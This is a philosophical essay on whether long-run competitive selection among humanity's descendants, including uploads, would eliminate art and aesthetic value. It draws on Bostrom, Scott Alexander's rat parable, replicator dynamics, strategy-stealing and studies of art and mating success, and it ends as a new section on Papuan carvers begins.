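# Would competition strip away art? Aesthetic value in selected descendants

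## Art, aesthetic value and competitive selection

People in virtually every known culture make things for others to look at or listen to with pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007), objects to which their makers gave a marked aesthetic interest first appeared hundreds of thousands of years ago. The habit may not last. Music, ornament and poetry take time and materials, and if a long period of competition shapes humanity's successors, those who spend little on such things may come to outnumber those who spend a lot. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes futures of this sort. The subject involves both a forecast of what competition would do to art and a judgement of whether art is worth keeping.

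### Making, works, appreciation and value

The word "art" can refer to an activity, its products, a way of responding to them, or a kind of worth. Here it means the activity of making things or performances at least partly so that someone will appreciate how they look, sound or read, or how their parts fit together. Works are the products of this activity. Aesthetic appreciation means attending to something for its own sake, with enjoyment or admiration, whether or not it is art. Aesthetic value is the worth that a thing or an experience has because of its beauty, expressiveness or form.

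Any of these can occur without the rest. A potter whose bowl collapses on the wheel has been making art, though no work results and there is nothing to admire. A dull portrait in a locked attic is a work that nobody is making or looking at, and it may have no beauty either. The paintings in the Chauvet cave in southern France also went unseen from about 21,500 years ago, when rockfalls sealed the cave, until 1994. Appreciation needs neither an artist nor a work, since people enjoy sunsets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Experience* (2023) includes the pleasure of following an elegant theorem. People can also admire things that do not deserve it. A magnificent canyon that no one has ever visited is a common but contested example of aesthetic value on its own. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley took a thing's aesthetic value to lie in its capacity to gratify those who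 experience it correctly and completely, and an unvisited canyon has that capacity. Someone who thinks that only experiences have worth will reply that the canyon has no value yet.

So competition could eliminate one of the four without eliminating another. Descendants might write songs for sale that nobody enjoys, or give up songs and still delight in proofs.

Philosophers disagree about all of these definitions. Defining art by its aesthetic aim leaves out, or at best strains to include, works such as *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp said he had chosen for its lack of aesthetic features. It may also let in well-kept lawns and handsome cars. A rival approach defines art by ancestry. On Stephen Davies's view, art traditions all descend from prehistoric beginnings, and a thing can count as art by belonging to a form that such a tradition recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy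 entry on art raises the worry that a tradition could then change in any way and remain an art tradition. The worry is serious for a question about the far future, because if anything that descends from painting counts as art, descendants cannot lose art while the tradition continues, however little they care how anything looks. The aesthetic definition leaves open whether they would lose it.

Gary Iseminger holds that to appreciate a quality in a thing is to find the experience of that quality valuable in itself. A dealer who studies a canvas only to estimate its price is therefore not appreciating it. This account continues an older idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) traces to the 18th century, that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that people find things beautiful whether or not they expect to gain by them. They may still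 gain, just as parents' love for their children spreads the parents' genes even though parents seldom love for that reason. Selection responds only to an activity's effect on the competition, whatever its motive.

The main dispute about aesthetic value is over what makes it a value. Hedonists, who hold the prevailing view, say that beautiful things are worth having because experiencing them gives pleasure. Their critics say that such things please because they are already good. Susan Wolf, for instance, points out that most readers apparently prefer *The Da Vinci Code* to *Middlemarch*, but that this does not make it the better novel. Hedonists reply that the relevant pleasure is that of a fully informed reader. The difference could matter a good deal for descendants with altered tastes. The critics can say that a population bored by *Middlemarch* is failing to notice something, whereas hedonists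 first have to settle whose pleasure counts.

### How competitive selection works

In competitive selection, variants that gain more resources or leave more copies make up a growing share of the population. The biologist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal growth), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called these principles perhaps the most commonly cited summary of Darwin's theory.

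Differences in growth rate compound like interest. If one type grows at rate a and another at rate b, the ratio of the first to the second after time t is its starting value multiplied by e^((a − b)t). Even a gap of one percentage point a year changes the ratio tenfold in about 230 years.

Lewontin describes a laboratory case that involves almost nothing beyond the three conditions. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a solution with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced new variants. When a substance that hinders copying was present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes if the raw materials lasted. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage.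 Fitness depends on the environment, so a trait that helped in the past may stop helping when conditions change.

Selection can happen without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, but one divides faster, the slower strain keeps growing in number while its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

Selection can also work regardless of what carries the inheritance. In the evening primrose, pollen with one version of a certain gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 in fertilisation, and Lewontin calculates that, if nothing opposed it, the other version would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. He also counts cultural inheritance, and the Amish show how strong its effect can be. They have six to seven children per family on average, and nearly 90 percent of the children join the church as adults, according to the Ohio radio station WYSO (2024), so each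 couple adds about six members to the next generation. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* puts the North American Amish at about 177,910 in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, a doubling roughly every 20 years.

The Shakers are a celibate Christian movement that depends on outsiders joining. They numbered in the thousands by the early 1800s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026). WAMC's *Hancock Shaker Village CEO on departure, legacy* (2026) puts their number at two by the autumn of 2026. Celibacy is probably not the whole explanation, since many American utopian communities shrank after the Civil War. Yet people still admire Shaker furniture and buildings, and still sing "Simple Gifts". Shakers could not pass their celibacy on to children, but anyone who saw a Shaker chair could pick up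 its style, which has outlived nearly all of the people who first cared for it.

Firms fit the scheme more loosely. They differ in their methods, they carry those methods from year to year and into new branches, and the more profitable ones can grow faster, but few have anything like offspring. Bostrom extends the term "reproductive success" to cover the spread of forms of organization and the duplication of minds. This usage is reasonable as long as it isn't treated as evidence. Lewontin himself warned in 1970 that biologists had almost no direct verification of selection on units other than the individual organism. The spread of a custom or a type of firm does not by itself show selection, since planning, fashion or luck could also have caused it.

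Selection can also act in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin's example is a fungus in which a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell, but any fungus left with only mutant particles dies. Something similar could be true of art if it put the individuals who practised it at a disadvantage but helped their group compete with other groups.

### Descendants, and what copying changes

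Descendants here are whatever agents come after present people and from them. They may be biological people, uploads, or AI systems, which come from people in the sense that people build them. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer from a scan of a human brain. In the procedure Bostrom sketches, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct a map of the neurons and their connections, and run a model of the whole on a sufficiently powerful computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. An upload would begin with some human's taste in music, but an AI system might not.

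Copying is faster than sexual reproduction. A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. A copied upload is an adult at once. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would have about a billion copies after a month, if there were enough machines to run them.

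A copy would also resemble its original more closely than a child resembles its parents. A child receives a reshuffled half of each parent's genes and none of their memories, and can pick up a parent's love of the cello only through upbringing. A copy starts with that love and with everything the original learned from years of practice. Its makers could also check it against the original before running it, which would make copying errors very rare.

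Selection can work without copying errors as long as uploads differ, and the first people to become uploads would already differ in how much they cared for anything besides work. Such exact copying would keep a taste for art from fading between generations, but it would transmit indifference to music as reliably as love of it. The type that made more copies of itself would gain share faster than any human family could. New differences would also arise, as Bostrom notes, when uploads learned new things, enhanced their abilities or exchanged parts of their minds.

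### Surplus and subsistence

Subsistence is the income an agent needs just to keep going, whether it buys food and shelter or electricity and computing time. Surplus here means resources beyond what an agent needs to hold its place in the competition. The two thresholds can be far apart. A shipping company with a full treasury has no surplus if its rivals are spending every dollar on new ships and it must match them or lose its trade. A poor farmer whom nobody is trying to displace may have some surplus in free evenings.

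Many people today have a large surplus by historical standards. Bostrom attributes this to the world economy having long grown faster than the world's population, which must happen for average income to rise. Population has grown more slowly because humans reproduce slowly and most people want fewer children than they could support. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that higher wages would lead to more surviving children, which would push wages back down. He looks wrong about the past two centuries because of these two limits on population growth. Uploads that copied themselves freely would remove both limits.

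Suppose that each upload has a thousand times the income it needs to keep running, that total output stays fixed, and that the population doubles every week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads, and average income is slightly below subsistence. Even if the economy doubled every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, average income would fall to that level little more than a day later. Settling other planets would not help for long, because even with expansion at the speed of light, resources would grow only as a power of elapsed time, while the population grows exponentially. Bostrom concludes that without social limits on reproduction, average income would fall until frequent copying became unaffordable.

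Whether art could survive such competitive pressure depends on what it does for those who have it. Art that only uses up resources needs a surplus to persist. But if art helps an agent win partners or customers, the agent needs to spend resources on it to keep its position, so art can persist even where there is no surplus.

### Prediction and evaluation

The predictive question is whether competitive selection would strip art and the love of beauty from our descendants. Answering it would not settle the evaluative question, which is whether people living now would still consider aesthetic value worth keeping once they understood where it came from. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen has proved fitter, but nobody would call its victory a good thing. Selection could also remove things of little value. Bostrom doubts that the costly pursuit of fashion has much worth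 apart from its social benefits, and the world might be no worse if competition ended it. Growth rates would not show whether selection had removed something precious or something worthless.

Even if people would still want beauty to last after long and well-informed reflection, it might not. Valuing beauty gives people no advantage over their rivals unless they use whatever power they have to change the terms of the competition.

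The two questions draw on some of the same facts. The reasons humans developed art bear on whether their successors will keep it, and some philosophers think a value's origin can also undermine it.

It is harder to see why art would survive competition than why honesty or care for children would. Agents who keep their agreements find partners more easily, so some honesty has an obvious reason to persist wherever agents trade. Humans who neglect their infants leave fewer descendants, although this would not apply to uploads that copy themselves as adults. Bostrom lists dancing, joking and writing poetry among the things people do that are not useful in any narrow sense, and observes that our Pleistocene ancestors already did many such things, so modern wealth cannot explain them. Art takes effort and appears in nearly every culture, so it may have a use that is hard to see, in which case it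 could last as long as that use does. Or it may be a by-product of traits that selection favoured, and then its future depends on whether descendants keep those traits.

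## The argument that competition removes art

If art doesn't benefit the agents who make it, a long competition seems bound to eliminate it. The argument is easiest to see in a story about rats and a scenario about minds at work.

### The rats and the workers

In a 2014 story by the blogger Scott Alexander, the first rats on an island full of edible plants lounge about, eat and compose great works of art. Each has a dozen children, who each have a dozen more, and soon the island has 10,000 rats, the most it can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so it loses slightly fewer members than the rest. Eventually no rat composes anything, and any sect that tries to bring art back dies out.

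In the story, art disappears because the rats that abandon it eat a little better, not because any rat turns against it or decides that the island should do without it. Public spirit disappears in the same way. If one sect limits itself to two children per couple to relieve the crowding, the descendants of less considerate rats soon outnumber it.

Bostrom's scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", has conscious workers in place of hungry animals. Humans tend to enjoy art, humour, dancing, games and friendship for their own sake. Bostrom accepts that these tendencies were adaptive in the past, but asks why anyone should be confident that they will remain so. The fittest workers of the future might do nothing except intense, repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom offers this as a possibility, not a prediction, to challenge the belief that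 evolution, having produced minds and cultures, will keep moving in a good direction.

The workers need not be miserable, and could love their work while caring about nothing else. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that competition might make digital minds concentrate better, enjoy their work more or fear failure more. They might also lose traits that were no longer useful to them, as whales lost their feet.

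Competition has already imposed a way of life that few would have chosen. In Assadi's account of prehistory, farming spread because it produced more food on the same land. Farmers therefore outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years most foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet the early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the people they replaced. This precedent supports the general worry about competition more than the specific worry about art, since farming peoples kept singing and decorating their pots.

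### Five premises

Without the rats, the argument rests on five premises:

1. Agents differ in how much they spend on art, counting time, materials and computing power.
2. Their children, copies or imitators inherit the difference.
3. Spending on art brings no competitive return.
4. The competition is lasting and leaves no surplus.
5. Nothing restrains it.

If all five premises are true, the art-makers' share of the population falls towards zero and they eventually die out. The first three meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, so they are enough to shrink the art-makers' share. The fourth rules out a surplus, so the art-makers cannot keep up their numbers on spare resources. The fifth excludes laws, customs and anything else that might change which agents do well.

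Alexander used the Canaanite god Moloch as a symbol for traps of this kind, and *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* turns the rat story into a mathematical model. Let x be the art-makers' share of the population, and let f_A and f_N be the average reproductive success of art-makers and of everyone else. The replicator equation, a basic tool of evolutionary game theory, then gives the rate at which the share changes:

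dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_N)

The share falls as long as f_N is larger than f_A. It stays constant only at 0 or 1, and a single abandoner is enough to start it falling from 1.

The essay treats the rats as players of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Art-makers are the cooperators, random pairs meet at each step, and their payoffs determine how many offspring they have. But competition could remove art without a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators help their partners, so the average payoff drops as they vanish, but a rat's art need not help any other rat find food. If it doesn't, average fitness rises as the art-makers disappear, and the only loss is the enjoyment the rats got from art.

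The difference matters because cooperation can be protected in ways that art might not be. A commenter on the essay points out that cooperation can survive if the same players meet repeatedly. The essay's author agrees and adds that spatial structure can have the same effect. Players who remember past games can refuse to help those who cheated them. These mechanisms would not protect a rat's poetry unless it benefited other rats.

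### How long it would take

Suppose that one of the 10,000 rats abandons art, and that art-makers are 1% less likely to survive than abandoners. The ratio of abandoners to art-makers starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of 1/0.99 in each generation. It reaches one to one after ln(9,999) ÷ −ln(0.99) generations, which is about 916. With a 10% disadvantage, it takes about 87 generations.

At 25 years per generation, humans would take nearly 23,000 years to go through 916 generations. Uploads that copied themselves daily would take about two and a half years.

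This calculation leaves out luck, since a lone rat that abandons art may drown before it breeds. Suppose the number of surviving offspring varies at random in the usual way (a Poisson distribution). If art-makers have a 1% disadvantage, a single rat that abandons art has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. If they have a 10% disadvantage, the chance is about 19%. Art would therefore survive most individual cases of abandonment, but if rats kept abandoning it, one of them would eventually found a lasting line.

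The outcome also depends on whether descendants of those who abandoned art return to it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 offspring of abandoners takes art up again. With a 1% disadvantage, the art-makers' share x loses roughly 0.01 × x(1 − x) to selection in each generation and gains 0.001 × (1 − x) from the returners. These balance when x is 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or a tenth of the population. In general, the share settles at the reversion rate divided by the disadvantage. A 10% disadvantage would reduce it to one rat in a hundred, whereas a disadvantage smaller than the reversion rate would let art-makers take over again. If the children of art-makers also drop art at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the share in the 1% case falls from 10% to 9%.

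So the story's ending requires either a large disadvantage or very faithful inheritance. In Alexander's story, any revival of art dies out within a few generations. A sect of 100 art-making rats with a 1% disadvantage would take about 69 generations to halve. To shrink to a single rat in seven generations, it would need a disadvantage of nearly 50%.

### Dying out and losing share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and pursuits that they enjoy for their own sake. He distinguishes two senses in which rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents go extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

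If two lineages start with equal wealth, and one spends nothing on art and grows by 2.0% a year while the other spends some of its wealth on art and grows by 1.9%, the art-loving lineage will hold about 27% of their combined wealth after 1,000 years and less than 1% after 5,000. Yet its own wealth will have grown about 149-million-fold in the first 1,000 years, so it could support more orchestras than anyone has ever had even as its share shrinks.

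Bostrom would count even this as a disaster, because the faster-growing agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better purposes. Strictly enforced property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned and any new territory they reached first, and more efficient rivals would usually get there before them. This complaint may seem excessive to someone who cares only that great music continues to exist, but not to someone who wants as much of it as possible.

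The lineage may not be able to keep growing richer as its share shrinks, either. At 1.9% a year for 5,000 years, its wealth would multiply by a 41-digit number, which no stock of matter could support. Once total resources stop growing, a lineage that keeps losing share starts to run out of resources, even if it has lost share peacefully for millennia. Bostrom also doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep much stronger rivals from taking their property in the long run.

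### Exact copies

Descendants other than uploads might also inherit their tastes exactly. Bostrom suggests that designers could encrypt a replicator's control system so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it, and that biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations or clone themselves. But a tenth of the rats kept composing only because a few descendants of abandoners returned to art. Exact copying would prevent those returns too, so the balance point would be zero.

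The art-lovers need a population without abandoners, and Bostrom gives reasons to think they could not get one. At least some people alive today would, as uploads, happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves. He sees no way to remove such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. Keeping new abandoners from appearing as minds learn and change might require a society that forbids experiment and never reorganises itself, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

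He does suggest a milder precaution, the safety pact. Before altering her mind, an upload could make a copy of herself and give it the power to reverse the change if it dislikes the result. A violinist who wanted a better memory for contracts could use such a pact to make sure she kept playing the violin. But her pact would not constrain a neighbour who never cared for music and made no pact.

Ordinary human inheritance is much less reliable, and even a group with many births can shrink if too many children leave. If couples in a sect have eight children each but only a fifth of the children stay, every two members leave 1.6 in the next generation, and the sect shrinks unless it wins converts. The Amish grow because they keep nearly all of their children. A culture of pure work would also have to keep its children, some of whom would presumably hear music. Uploads might avoid this problem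 by copying adults who had already heard music and felt nothing.

### Putting art off

Art-lovers could also compete as hard as everyone else now and make their art later. Suppose a lineage that waits grows at 2.0% a year, while one that pays for music all along grows at 1.9%. After 1,000 years, the first would have about 2.7 times the wealth of the second. It could then spend five-eighths of its wealth on music and still have as much left as the second. Loving art would therefore not put a lineage at a competitive disadvantage, even though spending on art would bring no competitive advantage, as the argument requires.

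Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two writers on the long-term future and AI. He adds that postponement only works if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing. That might happen in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another and no rival could invade. It is unclear whether anyone would wait that long. On the rats' island, it never becomes safe to stop competing, because the crowding never ends.

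Christiano's broader claim, known as strategy-stealing, is that agents with almost any goals can copy the most competitive strategy and later use the resources they gain to pursue those goals. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In Hex, for example, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the second player's winning plan. Likewise, an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with happy people could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they did with them at the end.

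One weakness in the claim is that the postponing lineage must pass down its desire for art for 1,000 years without acting on it. To preserve that desire, it must check each copy, supervise each colony and turn down improvements that might change what its members want. A rival that does not care what its successors value can skip these precautions, copy itself freely and try riskier designs. If the precautions reduce the lineage's annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, its growth rate is back at 1.9%, and it has gone without music in the meantime.

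Strategy-stealing also fails against agents that want only to grow, which are sometimes called locusts. Most agents want resources for some further purpose, so they have a reason not to waste them. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let its owner reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker or an art-lover would object, since each wants the galaxy for something else, but a locust would burn it. An art-lover who copied the locust's strategy completely would have nothing left for art.

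Two countries in an arms race may each wish that both would spend less, and a treaty they could trust would leave both better off. The paperclip-maker and the art-lover could strike a similar bargain over the galaxies. But locusts have no reason to make such a deal, because they are already getting what they want. Restraint by the art-lover would not persuade them either, so the only remedies left are to prevent such agents from arising or to keep them from growing powerful.

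It is a little unfair, though, to search all conceivable values for ones that beat one's own. A real competition starts from the values that actual agents have, and it may never produce a locust. Locusts would also take much less from everyone else if whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources. But locusts could evolve gradually. An agent that comes to enjoy growth for its own sake may grow slightly faster than one that tolerates growth as a means to something else, and selection could move a population a long way in that direction.

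Competitors could all regret losing art at first, but later disagree about whether it is worth having. On the island, the rats who still love art would welcome a rule that gave every rat an hour a day to compose. The first rats to give up art might welcome it too, if they did so only from hunger. Their descendants may have no taste for art, and would see the rule only as a loss of an hour's food. Assadi makes the general point that competition can change what agents value, so even if someone later gains the power to stop competition, it will already have shaped the future they choose.

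### How long the surplus might last

Competition has not stripped everything away so far. Alexander's essay gives four reasons, which *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* lists as excess resources, physical limitations, utility maximisation (the need to satisfy customers and voters) and coordination. Alexander considers only coordination a good reason, because he expects the others to fail in time.

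The economist Robin Hanson calls the present age of plenty the "dream time". While resources are abundant, people can spend time on music and philosophy without being replaced by competitors who don't. Alexander compares this to a dead whale on the sea floor, where the animals that find it have more food than they could want until their population grows to match the supply.

Assadi gives two reasons to expect the dream time to end. First, a fixed stock of resources may yield only so much wealth, in which case Malthusian scarcity could return even without uploads. Second, if invention slowed down, selection would have longer to work under the same conditions. Modern technology changes so quickly that a custom that succeeds in one decade may not succeed in the next, so no set of customs has time to displace the others. Most of today's waste, including harmless waste, may survive only because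 rivals haven't had time to exploit it.

Critics of the rat story often point to how much cooperation and generosity exist. "Meditations on Moloch" replies that they must also show that these do not depend on a temporary surplus. That demand is fair, but evidence gathered during a surplus cannot show that the surplus is temporary either.

Physical limits protect art in a narrower way. Even a ruthless employer lets human workers rest, because people who never slept would soon get less done, and people sing when they rest. Uploads would lose this protection if someone found a way to remove their tiredness.

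Trade in art can support musicians only as long as the buyers have a surplus or get something useful from what they hear. A band can earn a living from people who pay to hear it, but those listeners then bear the expense. If hearing music does nothing for their competitive position, selection works against them, and the band loses its audience.

### Restraining selection

Bostrom thinks people could change which agents do well. They could ban the most dangerous ways of life, but this crude approach would also prevent useful work. He prefers taxes on efficient, joyless activity and subsidies for eudaemonic agents. Society's laws and institutions already partly determine who counts as fit, so he does not regard this as propping up the weak. Not everyone would have to love art. Agents without inner life might make everyone richer, and they would be a threat only if they took over the places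 where eudaemonic agents live.

The subsidy could be small. If the two lineages had equal wealth and a government each year gave 0.05% of the faster lineage's wealth to the slower one, both would grow at about 1.95% and neither would gain on the other.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value art could preserve it just by paying for it privately. First, joyless agents that became powerful enough might seize their neighbours' property, openly or by influencing the law. Second, over very long periods some art-lovers or their descendants might lose their love of art, and their numbers would shrink unless as many others gained it. Third, there is a free-rider problem. Suppose that a million people each value the survival of art at $100, and that securing it would cost $10 million. All of them would be better off if each paid $10. But a single contribution makes almost no difference,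 so each person is tempted to keep the money and hope that the others pay.

Even open war might not eliminate the eudaemonic agents, since minds that can plan can also form alliances. Bostrom imagines that advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to one side. Some art lovers might then strike a good bargain with the winning coalition, which could not later betray them. He considers this a risky and resource-intensive way to reach security.

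A local government would also face competition from its neighbours. If the region with the two lineages had a neighbour that started equally rich and grew at 2.0%, the neighbour would be about 1.6 times as rich after 1,000 years. Selection would continue among governments instead of individuals, and a government that foresaw this might cut its arts budget well before it fell behind. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code that enforced itself. To hold distant colonies, it could give every settler a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. He also admits that an oppressive singleton could become permanent.

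Assadi is less strict about what would be needed to prevent an evolutionary future, which he defines as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence might each be enough.

Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, responded to the danger of overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved along one each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones, and they policed the system themselves. Powers competing across a planet or beyond would find it much harder to check on one another. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament in which contestants had to hide a flaw in software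 for inspecting warheads. The winning program looked legitimate but would accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real weapon. Rivals who agreed to let each other's artists live in peace might have to verify things even harder to inspect than a warhead.

A strong defence would make agreement unnecessary. Remote islands protected some foragers from farmers until ships could reach them, and Assadi suggests that the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean may be an example. An art-loving community behind such a barrier could spend all day composing without losing its home. Like the slower lineage, it could still become a smaller share of the total as everyone outside expanded.

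Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound for those who think that competition must win if none of them holds:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of these)

Someone who puts each factor at one half must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. Even at one fifth each, the chance is at least 0.8%. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires a lot of confidence about politics or technology, but he does not argue for particular numbers.

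The bound does not apply directly to art. Even if nobody chose the future, it could be full of music if making music helped its makers compete, and a world government could choose a future with no music.

### Whether the rats' art was useless

The argument requires that art use up resources without helping a rat compete, and the story simply stipulates this. One reader of Alexander's essay replied that the story has the order of events backwards. When food was plentiful, the rats would have done nothing but eat and mate. Only when it ran short would some of them have turned creative, because a rat that painted itself with bigger muscles than it had would attract more mates. On this account, the rats took up art because they were competing, so any art that competition threatens is art that competition first produced.

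Art's long history favours the reply. Counting from only 200,000 years ago, art has lasted for about 8,000 human generations. If most people in that time lived near the limit of their food supply, an inherited disadvantage of even 1% would have eliminated art long ago, unless enough people in each generation took it up anew. Either art was useful enough to offset its disadvantages for most of that time, or it kept returning as a by-product of something else that was.

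Another reader answered that competition builds complicated traits that exploit regularities in the environment, then gradually removes them when those regularities disappear or agents find better ones. For example, many cave fish are blind or eyeless, although their ancestors in open water could see. Eyes originally arose through selection, but that did not preserve them in the dark.

The same could be true of art. Painting gains a rat mates only while rats choose mates by their pictures, and Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays would keep their value among minds that could verify each other's qualities directly. But if art trained a skill that any successful agent needs, or was a by-product of one, competition might preserve it even on a crowded island. We can't tell from the rat story which is closer to the truth, because it doesn't explain why the rats started composing.

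## Why humans make and enjoy art

Ernst Grosse, an early theorist of the origins of art, was already arguing in 1897 that art has lasted too long to be useless. In *Aesthetic fitness*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2001) names him among several writers of the period who struggled to explain what art was for.

Researchers have since proposed many uses for art. In most of their accounts, art is an adaptation, a heritable trait that spread because it helped people's ancestors survive or reproduce. In others, it is a by-product that had no such benefit but came with traits that did. Each account implies different conditions under which descendants would keep making art.

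### Courtship

Miller thinks that art evolved to impress potential mates. Carving a good figure takes a steady hand, planning and years of practice, and someone who is ill or slow to learn will do it badly. A person who prefers the better carver therefore tends to get a healthier and cleverer partner, and children who inherit some of those advantages. Over many generations, artists become more skilled and audiences better at judging skill. Miller calls art a "fitness indicator", a trait whose quality reveals its owner's health, fertility and genes. It is also a costly signal, a display that people can believe because those who lack the advertised quality could not produce it. He compares art to the peacock's tail and to the decorated bowers that male bowerbirds build to attract females.

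Genes matter here because harmful mutations keep arising. Miller cites an estimate that human ancestors acquired 1.6 new ones per person in each generation. A brain depends on many genes, so a difficult performance might reveal genetic damage that a glance at someone's body would miss.

Miller (1999) points out in *Sexual selection for cultural displays* that artists need not be thinking about sex, just as a man's beard advertises his maturity without needing a motive.

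The courtship account can explain why artistic talent varies so much. Selection for survival tends to reduce genetic differences, which is why nearly everyone can walk, but a display helps people choose a mate only if some perform it much better than others. Miller therefore predicts large, partly heritable differences in artistic ability and a strong correlation between artistic ability and intelligence. These predictions are weak tests because Miller himself says that every mental trait geneticists have studied is partly heritable. He also admits that if art advertises intelligence, it will be easy to mistake for a side effect of it. A better test is whether artists are more successful at finding mates and having children.

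### Artists' partners and children

In *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans*, Nettle and Clegg (2005) surveyed 425 British adults, including poets, visual artists and residents of a small town. Of the 425, 241 produced no poetry or art, 57 produced it as a hobby, 60 were serious about it and 67 were professionals. Each person reported how many partners they had had since age 18, in bands from none to more than twenty.

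The serious and professional artists had more sexual partners than everyone else, after adjusting for age and sex. According to Live Science's *Creative Types Have More Sex Partners*, the creative group averaged between four and ten, compared with about three for the others. But the artists had no more children than anyone else and had spent no more of their adult lives in steady relationships.

Selection depends on how many descendants people leave, and contraception has weakened the link between having more partners and having more children. More partners might have meant more children 50,000 years ago, especially for men. But the survey relied on people's own descriptions of their art and their love lives, so some of the correlation could come from people exaggerating both. Artists' way of life could also bring them more partners even if nobody admired their art.

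Miller expected men to display more than women because extra matings can increase a man's number of children more than a woman's. Nettle and Clegg found that making art was associated with about the same increase in partners for both sexes, but they did not test whether men put more effort into art.

A much larger study, *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2014), tested the courtship account's predictions on more than 10,000 Swedish twins and found evidence against it. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the twins were born between 1959 and 1985 and first answered questions about sex in 2005 or 2006. Several years later they took an IQ test and listening tests of pitch, melody and rhythm. They also reported how many children they had and rated their musical achievement from one (no involvement in music)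 to seven (a professional with major recognition).

The more musical twins did not have more partners, although they should have if music evolved to attract mates. Men and women who did well on the listening tests first had sex later than those who did badly, and musical people of both sexes were less inclined towards short-term relationships. The only result that favoured the theory was that men with greater musical achievement had more children. The correlation was 0.09, so musical achievement accounted for less than 1% of the variation in family size.

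Even a correlation that weak could matter over hundreds of generations if it were genetic. Researchers can check this by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Mosing and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.41 between musical achievement and number of children in men, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true value might well be zero (p = 0.19). Their estimate of the genetic correlation between men's scores on the listening tests and their IQ was more certain, at 0.56. That result is equally consistent with Miller's view that music reveals intelligence and with the view that musical ability is a side effect of intelligence.

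Defenders of the courtship account can reply that musicians may attract better partners instead of more of them, as Mosing and her colleagues acknowledged. *The sexual selection of creativity*, a review that favours Miller's side, interprets the Swedish results as fitting a pattern in which both sexes use music to win long-term partners. *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* adds that most of the Swedish measures came from surveys designed for other purposes. These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the theory, because counting partners cannot test it if many partners would confirm it in Britain and few can be made to fit it in Sweden.

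The theory has more support when researchers ask people what they like. Ravignani (2018), in *Darwin, Sexual Selection, and the Origins of Music*, cites findings that women prefer better performers as long-term partners. *The Collector Hypothesis* describes an experiment in which people who explicitly compared artists with non-artists rated the artists higher on almost every scale, including attractiveness. But stated preferences can have little effect on whom people end up with. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* cites research on married couples in which "artistic-intelligent" was the third most important factor in what people wanted from a mate. It explained 4.5% of the variance, compared with 16% for "kind and considerate". Because this factor combines art with intelligence, art alone could explain even less.

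### The Papuan carvers

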